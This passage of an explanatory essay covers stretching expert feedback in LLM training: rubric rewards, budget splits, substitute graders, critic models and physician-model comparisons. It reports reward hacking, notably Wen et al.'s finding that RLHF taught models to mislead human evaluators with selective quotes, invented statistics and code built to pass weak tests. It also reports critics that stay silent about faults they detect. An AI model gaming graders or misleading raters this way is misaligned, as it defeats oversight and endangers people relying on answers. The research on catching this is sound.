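The remedy that the paper tests, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Write $q_i = 1$ if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one, and $q_i = 0$ otherwise. For groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

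In the ramipril example, one group, with a total weight of 16, could contain the advice to ask first, the statement that ibuprofen can affect ramipril and the ban on denying the interaction. The criteria about the kidneys, dehydration and paracetamol would form a second group with a total weight of 6. Answer B would then get 16 out of 22, or 0.73, and the answer that skips the advice would get 0.27.

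A language model groups the criteria before training and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, which names an error that loses all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with simpler changes.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
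| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, with one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights made almost no difference, so neither length nor the choice of weights was the main problem. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss without rewriting any criteria. But having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score is much simpler than ProRubric and did as well in medicine. ProRubric's advantage over this method was clearer in science, where the criteria required actual derivations.

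None of the trained models in the table came close to the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1. With either the weighted sum or ProRubric, a strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought appropriateness back towards that level, but only by stopping the model from learning. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a model can raise its score by adding material. Two graders compared the ProRubric model's answers with the untrained model's without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had also created the groups and scored both measures in the table, mostly preferred the ProRubric model's answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 80% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. No clinicians read the answers.

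The problem also varied by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue in a separate test, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and those criteria gave the worse answers higher scores. Training on rubrics of that kind instead of model-written ones might well have led to the same collapse if the scores had been added up in the same way.

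*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had already found that graders with a rubric preferred the trained model while graders without one preferred the original. It identifies two causes. The first is that a weak grader gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet, such as when the answer satisfies only half of a compound criterion or only touches on the right topic. The second is that the rubric omits some faults, which even a better grader then can't penalise. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even with a strong grader, rubric-free graders preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The pharmacist can help with the second cause by reading answers from partway through training and adding criteria for new faults. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers an automatic defence, which leaves out randomly selected criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely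 on a fixed template.

A developer can also use the rubric to select responses for SFT instead of using RL. In the September study, fine-tuning the same Qwen model on responses that had each scored highest out of six raised its appropriateness score to 66.3, well above where it started, and its coverage by about 9 points. The model lost about 5 points on both a medical exam and a test of graduate-level science, and if a stronger model wrote the responses, some of the gain came from copying that model. But imitating selected answers doesn't involve the thousands of scored attempts through which RL can train a model to satisfy the easiest criteria.

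## Spreading limited expert time over a large training run

During RL, every response the policy writes needs a score. At 64 responses per step, a run of about 1,560 steps needs 100,000 scores. A pharmacist who spent four minutes on each would need almost 6,700 hours, or about three and a half years of full-time work. At Mercor's reported average of $111 an hour, that would cost about $740,000. Most projects can pay for only hundreds or thousands of expert judgments, so each one has to affect the scores of many responses that no expert reads.

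### What 200 hours would buy

Suppose the developer can pay for 200 hours of a pharmacist's time, which would cost about $22,000. (The minutes in this table are invented but plausible.)

| Form of feedback | Minutes each | Number in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of two responses | 4 | 3,000 |
| Critiques | 10 | 1,200 |
| Ideal responses | 30 | 400 |

The numbers aren't enough to decide which form of feedback to collect, even though they make comparisons look like the best use of expert time. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so all 3,000 choices would fit into 375 bytes. A single critique can take up that much space, although a training method may not be able to use all the information in it.

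Methods also differ in how much data they need before they work. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so using half of the experts' time on comparisons might achieve very little. The 400 ideal responses are also fewer than half of the 1,000 examples used to train LIMA.

The pharmacist's verdicts on the model's own answers go out of date as the model changes, so the developer should save some hours for mistakes that appear later. Having two pharmacists judge every item halves all the numbers in the table.

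### Dividing the budget between ideal responses and comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how to split a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, mainly on pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B models, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget, and preference pairs for DPO made up the rest. The four tasks were summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

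With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With larger budgets, favouring preference data worked better. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT, so a good split could reduce the data needed by three-quarters.

Skipping SFT entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave an answer with no working, and training on 10,000 preference pairs didn't teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Spending 10% of the budget on SFT first fixed this and improved results by 15–20%. Raghavendra and colleagues explain that DPO discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, so the model should already write in roughly the right way before DPO begins.

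The pharmacist takes 7.5 times as long to write an ideal response as to make a comparison, so splitting her work by number of items is very different from splitting it by hours.

| Use of the 200 hours | Ideal responses | Comparisons | Hours spent on ideal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal responses only | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| One ideal response for every three comparisons | about 286 | about 857 | 143 |
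| One ideal response for every nine comparisons | about 182 | about 1,636 | 91 |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |

Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated different prices, with a written response costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a preference. At most of these prices, doing some SFT and then spending more on preferences was worthwhile. This favours the third row, but the evidence is fairly weak because that row's total of about 1,800 examples is not far above the level at which SFT alone did best. A developer who starts from a finished assistant, which has already had SFT, may also need fewer ideal responses than one who starts from a pretrained model.

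The data for these experiments came from public datasets and GPT-4o, with none from professionals. GPT-4o also judged the summaries and the helpfulness of responses. The estimated human prices, $0.50 to $1 for a written response and $0.67 for a preference, are far below what experts charge. At $111 an hour, a written response from the pharmacist would cost $55.50 and a preference would cost $7.40.

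#### How much the exact split matters

A developer may not need to find the best split. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for all the splits that come close to it. If $r$ is the share spent on SFT and $P(r)$ the resulting performance, the acceptable splits for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \geq (1-\varepsilon) \max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

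If the best split gives 80% accuracy, then at a tolerance of 10%, any split that gives at least 72% is acceptable. On most tasks, the acceptable splits covered 55–75% of the possible range. The acceptable range was generally wider for larger models, and in the mathematics experiments it also widened as SFT examples became more expensive relative to preferences. The general pattern held for both DPO and GRPO.

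A drop from 80% to 72% is large, though, and could cancel out much of the gain from the expert data. The gap also widens with model size partly because 10% of a high score is more points than 10% of a low one.

Wang and colleagues suggest a cheap way to choose the split:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with five different splits at the full budget.
2. Find the splits within 5% or 10% of the best result.
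3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

In their existing results, this choice fell within a 5% tolerance for the larger model 94.3% of the time, and within a 10% tolerance 97.1% of the time. Choosing this way saves computing but not expert time, because testing all five splits requires enough ideal responses to use the whole budget and enough comparisons to use it again. The pharmacist would have to work 400 hours to decide how to divide 200. The developer could run the test on model-written data instead, if the best split for that data is close to the best split for the pharmacist's data.

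The main analysis also leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were too erratic. All the mixtures in the pharmacist's table are smaller than that. Neither study included critiques, so there is no comparable evidence on whether 1,200 critiques would be a better choice.

### Training against a substitute grader

However the developer divides the hours, the pharmacist still can't score 100,000 responses. Christine Ye and Joe Benton tested a way to make her feedback go further in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They used a strong language model in place of the human expert. A weaker model did the routine grading, and the expert's feedback improved that grader during the run:

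1. The policy trains with RL against the scores of the substitute grader.
2. The expert regularly scores a small sample of new responses, and training stops when these scores fall.
3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's current responses.
4. The developer updates the grader with the critiques, and training continues.

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so it is important to stop in time. When they fine-tuned the grader, they replaced the second step with updates at fixed intervals, because fine-tuned graders were generally more robust.

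#### Why the grader needs fresh feedback

A grader can be useful early in training and harmful later without changing at all. Suppose the pharmacist and a substitute grader score the four answers about ibuprofen and ramipril as follows. (The scores are invented.)

| Answer | Pharmacist's score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: confidently denies the interaction | 2 | 6 |
| B: says to ask first because of the interaction | 5 | 5 |
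| C: also covers the kidneys and paracetamol | 6 | 5 |
| D: refuses to give medical advice | 3 | 0 |

Ye and Benton estimate the effect of a small training step on the expert's average score, $J$, roughly as

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{grader}}\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $A$ is an answer's score minus the average score for that prompt. If the policy writes all four answers equally often, the pharmacist's values of $A$ are −2, 1, 2 and −1, and the grader's are 2, 1, 1 and −4. The average product is 0.75, which is positive, so training should improve the answers by her standard, mainly by getting rid of the refusals.

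Once the policy no longer writes answer D, the average product for the other three is about −0.78, so training with the same grader now moves the policy towards the dangerous answer. The pharmacist can prevent this only if someone shows her the policy's new answers.

The formula was too optimistic, predicting improvement at many points where the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suspect that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long responses, are part of the reason. Reliably measuring the agreement between grader and expert also took on the order of 1,000 expert scores. At four minutes each, that many scores would use up a third of the pharmacist's budget.

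#### The two tasks and the results

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B learned to write stories of about 1,000 words on short suggested topics, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Both experts wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The substitute grader was based on the same model as the policy.

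Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then tested methods that use less expert time and measured the share of that gain each one recovered. Recovering 35% means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
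|---|---|---|
| Substitute grader with the expert's instructions, not updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| The same few graded examples in every grading prompt | little gain | little gain |
| Separate graded examples for each task | about 35% | no gain |
| Grader fine-tuned on a smaller set of critiques and scores | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
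| Grader fine-tuned on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped a lot with stories but not with research plans, where the unmodified grader did slightly better. Haiku's judgments of research plans may already have been close enough to the expert's that further instructions didn't help.

The strong model that played the expert wrote each rubric from just ten graded responses. For stories, the team generated 20 rubrics at a time, tested them against 800 of the expert's scores and used the best three together. The policy then wrote about 3,200 responses in every 50 training steps, after which the expert checked 100. Choosing rubrics and checking progress therefore used most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples. Updating the rubrics later in the run added little.

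Some few-shot prompts that used the same five examples for every story topic matched the expert's judgements well at first, but the policy over-optimised against them faster than against rubrics. Giving each topic its own examples worked about as well as rubrics but took around 5,000 expert samples.

Ye and Benton also tested whether it matters which responses the expert criticises. They compared random selection with choosing the responses on which the grader's own repeated scores varied most, and with choosing those on which the grader and expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the grader's agreement with the expert. They tested only the choice of a handful of responses for a prompt, from a pool of about 100, so selection could still matter when thousands of items go into training.

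#### Critiques and scores in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning taught the grader to produce the expert's critique and score on its own. For stories, the smallest version used 3,000 graded responses at the start and 1,500 more at each update, and it recovered about as much of the gain as a version with three times the data. The largest version used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more at each update, and it recovered the full gain. For research plans, 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update were enough to recover the full gain.

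The critiques were more useful than the scores. In one version, the grader saw the expert's critique but not the score, and wrote its own assessment. The team discarded assessments that referred to the critique, then trained the grader to produce the remaining ones without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% for stories, the same as when the grader also saw the score.

A grader trained only on scores did much worse, even with as much data as the largest version. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. However, that grader also produced its score without writing out any reasoning first, so some of its weakness may have come from that rather than from the missing critiques.

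Another experiment tested the value of fresh feedback by training new policies from the beginning with graders from different rounds. Policies trained with the second- or third-round grader recovered the full gain, but those trained with the first grader, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later graders had also seen more data, so fresh feedback may not be the only reason for the difference.

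#### Would it work with people?

As tested, the fine-tuning method wouldn't fit into 200 hours. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 critiques would take 500 hours. A twentieth of the samples used in direct training on stories is about 7,500, which would take 1,250 hours. A smaller first batch could make the grader worse, because fine-tuning Qwen's grader on a few samples reduced its agreement with the expert. Rubrics are more realistic. Most of the 3,000 samples used for them needed only a score, and at four minutes each, 3,000 scores would take 200 hours.

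The expert was also a language model, so the experiments didn't test cost, fatigue or disagreement among people. Its repeated scores for the same story varied by 4–5 points, but it always applied the same instructions. With human experts, a strict pharmacist might take over from a lenient one between two checks. The average score would then fall even if the answers were just as good, and the developer would stop training for no reason. To guard against this, each pharmacist could also score some responses from the previous check.

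Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, and runs that differed only in their random seed could over-optimise at quite different points. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) applies similar ideas to human feedback on how AI agents handle private information. Two to six people judged each pair of responses, marked what each response leaked or left out, and gave reasons. One of its two graders uses these notes to score new responses to the same prompt. The other learns from the notes in training and then works without them, so it can also score responses to prompts that nobody has annotated.

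Collecting feedback during training can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy continually as new choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, Google's Gemma models matched the results of conventional training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The method uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare, but it makes other changes too, so better selection may explain only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at one million labels. Even 20,000 comparisons would take the pharmacist more than 1,300 hours.

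### Sending only the difficult items to experts

A developer can save more expert time by letting a language model label the easy comparisons, but it is hard to find the model's mistakes without having an expert read every comparison.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for these mistakes with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair of responses.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
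3. The developer sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice.
4. GPT-4o's label stands where the support is strong. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the developer reverses the label. People judge some of the remaining doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most reliable GPT-4o labels, and the process repeats.

Suppose GPT-4o ranks answer A above answer B, but the reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The margin for GPT-4o's ranking is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so this pair might go to the pharmacist.

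The team tested the method on 161,000 comparisons of chatbot responses (HH-RLHF) and 93,000 comparisons of summaries (TL;DR). With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and with human labels for 7% of TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team then used DPO to train policies on the labelled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policies' responses to those the policies gave before DPO.

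| Source of the labels | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, a few human labels beat a full set. Xu and colleagues credit their filtering, which removes noisy labels. But the "human" labels came from the public datasets, not from new annotators, and the team had first trained a reward model on them and reversed the 20–25% that conflicted with its predictions. The labels treated as correct therefore partly reflected a model's predictions, and were probably easier for another reward model to learn than real experts' views would be.

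Besides choosing the right pairs for humans to label, the method counted each human label four times and left out many of GPT-4o's less reliable labels. In a test on chatbot responses that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight and filtering, the same number of human labels raised it to only 75.8%. A few thousand expert labels can easily be outweighed by a hundred thousand from a model. The random labels in the table may have had the same problem, since the description of that baseline mentions no extra weight or filtering. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of careful selection.

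These are also large numbers for experts. Six percent of 161,000 is almost 9,700 comparisons, or about 640 hours of the pharmacist's time.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reduces the labeling work by training a probe on a small set of labeled pairs, then using it to label the rest. The probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. It had 500 original labels, equivalent to about 33 hours of the pharmacist's work, while the comparison model had 50,000. In a small human evaluation, training the policy with IPO, a relative of DPO, gave better results on the probe's labels than on the original ones. With DPO itself, the probe's labels gave worse results than the original labels but better than random ones.

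Other methods send items to different kinds of grader. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most responses and a slower, more capable language model when the reward model is uncertain. A pharmacist could be a third level, grading cases that the stronger judge can't settle. According to *JABER* (2026), a method called QUORUM divides a fixed budget between people and language models and allows several judgments of the same item. *JABER* itself starts from an existing label and chooses the next check, taking into account that annotators may share a bias.

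Shared bias is a serious problem for any method that selects examples by uncertainty. If GPT-4o always accepts the claim that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to accept it too. The two models will agree, so the example will never reach the pharmacist. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the confident labels at the start, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data.

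The developer should therefore give the pharmacist a random sample of the confident labels as well as the doubtful ones. If 2% of the confident labels share an error, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to about 0.2% and takes 20 hours to check, a tenth of the budget. The check works only if the pharmacist recognises the error.

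## When experts miss errors or cannot improve the output

A pharmacist's review can fail to improve a model for two reasons. She may miss an error, for example by reading too quickly to notice the false claim in answer A that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril. She may also understand the whole answer but be unable to improve on it.

When an expert misses an error, her approval of the answer goes into the training data and makes the model more likely to repeat the error. This does more damage than being unable to improve a good answer, which mostly wastes the fee the developer paid her. Extra time or a good reference book may help her find errors, but won't necessarily help her write better than a model that already writes well.

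A developer can find out whether an expert is missing errors or is unable to improve the output by planting known errors in some good answers. If the expert misses them, her approval of other answers is weak evidence that those answers are correct. If she catches them all but her edits don't improve the unaltered answers, she can still check answers for errors.

### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. Five language models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. The researchers added hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain in some responses and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves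 out responses that refused the request.

| Tone requested | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers saw the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little financial reason to. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes.

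A reward model trained on such judgments could easily learn to give higher scores to a confident tone. More assertive responses got higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), and in a related experiment a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. Responses from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RL on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models' responses of the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call the Llama 2 evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

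The study didn't test domain experts. A pharmacist who knows about ramipril doesn't need to judge that answer by its tone, though she might rely on tone when the answer is about a drug she rarely dispenses. The researchers' own rates are also rough because they had only about 60 responses for each style.

Later projects have tried to control for style in their guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* told annotators that complex language should usually have no direct effect on their ranking, and that they should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses. Such rules can help a rater handle visible features like length and complex language, but they don't help her notice a factual error such as the false "does not interact".

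### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A model can learn to exploit whatever its raters overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of small models (7 billion parameters) before and after RL.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

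The team used two reward models for question-answering, in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed two simple tests, which imitated the checks the evaluators tended to make.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgments, before and after RL | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after RL |
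|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three runs, so a developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. In the first run, the evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time.

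Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, they consistently supported the wrong answer, using selective quotations or plausible invented statistics. The incorrect programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

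How far this applies to experts depends largely on time. Reading 5,000 tokens normally takes about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. A pharmacist with a reference book and no deadline should be much harder to mislead. However, the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit either, and the problem still appeared. When training rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than RL itself.

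Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe. The probe had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance. The models are old and the study covers only two tasks, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Models that write critiques for the rater

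OpenAI has tried to help raters by giving them a second model that points out possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), annotators listed the faults in short summaries. Some also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. These annotators found about 50% more faults than those who saw no critiques.

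Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another annotator had planted. Annotators with assistance found it 45% of the time, and those without found it 27% of the time. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Because assisted annotators wrote more critiques, they also made more invalid ones, about 0.4 per summary by these figures, compared with about 0.2 without assistance.

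A critic doesn't always report the faults it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised a flawed summary with how well they explained the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. A critic might therefore give answer A a low probability of being correct but never mention the interaction to the pharmacist.

#### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, in three main steps:

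1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into model-written code and describes it as if she had caught it in a review.
2. She compares several critiques of the code, already knowing where one real bug is.
3. A reward model learns to predict such ratings, and CriticGPT trains against it with RL.

Planting a bug in the code is a good way to avoid rewarding a critic that merely sounds convincing, because the rater can check whether the critique found the bug. Critiques of ordinary code might make obscure claims that the rater can't easily verify.

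The contractors who wrote the human critiques were much closer to domain experts than crowdworkers are. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, and CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular software libraries. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

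CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and deleted what they disagreed with wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. In general, a critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs but also invents more. The team could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. An invented interaction between paracetamol and ramipril could lead the pharmacist to give answer C a lower mark than it deserved.

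The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, and some contractors may have lowered their ratings because a critique was persuasive. Picking out suspicious answers is still useful to a developer with a large dataset.

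The study did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, a step that would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could remove some human biases but add others of its own. If every pharmacist on a project uses the same critic, its mistakes will appear in all their ratings.

#### Assistance since then

Several of the critics from 2025 described earlier write for a model that revises its own answer, with no human rater involved.

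TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes a more recent study, published in *Science*, of professionals working with a model. In one experiment, physicians decided on the next steps in treating five written cases. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, 41.9 higher than physicians using GPT-4, and 41 higher than GPT-4 alone. These differences imply that GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores by about 6.5 points, to almost the same level as GPT-4 alone.

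Those physicians were planning treatment, not rating answers, so the result isn't direct evidence about critics. It does show that an expert with an assistant won't necessarily do better than the assistant alone. When the expert does no better, a developer has to ask what the expert is adding.

### Physicians' answers compared with models' answers

When OpenAI built HealthBench, it had physicians answer health questions in September 2024, either unaided or by editing answers from the models of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the unaided answers scored lowest and that editing improved the models' answers. By April 2025, editing no longer gave an advantage, and unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 matched or beat the physicians' answers in all five areas of evaluation.

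HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, covers work that clinicians do themselves: consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote answers in their own specialties, with unlimited time and access to the web, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

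| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |

The model alone led physicians by only 4.4 points, so most of the 15-point lead came from the workspace. The choice of questions probably worked against the models. About a third of the questions came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been.

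In a separate comparison, one group of physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access, and a second group of physicians compared these with models' answers in 3,500 reviews. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on accuracy, completeness, communication and usefulness, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*. OpenAI, which sells the winning models, ran all of these comparisons.

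The *Science* study, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, had a similar result. Two experienced physicians and o1 made diagnoses from real emergency-department records, and two other physicians judged o1's diagnoses to be better.

In creative writing, by contrast, the professional writers hired by Chakrabarty and colleagues could still usually improve the models' prose, at least in 2024.

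### Whether developers still need experts

To conclude from the medical results that paying physicians for feedback is a waste of money, one must assume that the grading is fair to their answers, that the tests cover their work, and that better text is all they have to offer.

#### Is the grading fair?

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and the physicians who reviewed GPT-5.5 Instant's answers reached a similar verdict without using a model as a grader. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes an independent study in which general-purpose models outscored specialised medical tools on 500 HealthBench items. Twelve clinicians also placed the general-purpose models ahead after reviewing answers to 100 real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them.

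However, OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. A rubric can give low scores to good professional habits. A pharmacist asked about ibuprofen at the counter might first ask, "Do you have any kidney problems, or take a water tablet?" On the four-item positive rubric used earlier, that question earns 2 points out of 12, for mentioning the kidneys. Rubrics can also give high scores to long answers that cover everything, which busy doctors rarely write.

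A reviewer in a hurry may prefer a model's fluent but wrong answer to a physician's blunt but correct one, for the reasons that Hosking and Wen found. So when experts appear not to have improved a model's output, the reviewers may have missed its errors. The best check would be to have specialists verify every factual claim in both answers before choosing between them.

Still, unfair grading doesn't easily explain why physicians could improve the models' answers in September 2024 but not in April 2025. It would do so only if the newer models had mainly learned to write answers that score well on the rubrics. That may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

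#### Do the tests cover the work?

The tests have become much more realistic. HealthBench Professional includes documentation and research tasks, and the emergency-department experiment used unstructured records from several stages of a patient's visit. But the *Science* study tested only six aspects of clinical reasoning, all in text. Peter Brodeur, one of its lead authors, warned that a model could get the diagnosis right but still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

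Average scores can also hide the value of an expert who catches rare, serious errors. In an invented example, a pharmacist edits 100 answers from a model, of which 98 are good and two are dangerous. Her edits make each good answer 1 point worse, perhaps because she shortens it, and each dangerous answer 40 points better. The good answers lose 98 points in total and the dangerous ones gain 80, so the average drops by 0.18 points. On a benchmark, she would seem to have made the answers slightly worse, even though she fixed the two most likely to hurt someone. The obvious remedy is to have her correct only the answers with serious faults.

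#### Is better text all that experts contribute?

An expert's ideal response or correction helps supervised fine-tuning only if it is better than what the model would have written, or at least different in some useful way. If physicians can no longer write such responses, a developer has little reason to commission ordinary medical answers from them.

Judging answers requires less skill than writing them. If a model writes eight answers and a pharmacist reliably picks the best, the chosen answers will be better than the model's average, even if she couldn't have written any of them. McAleese and colleagues note that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate AI output than to demonstrate an ideal one. The method stops working when she can no longer tell which answer is best, and then help from a critic matters more than her writing skill.

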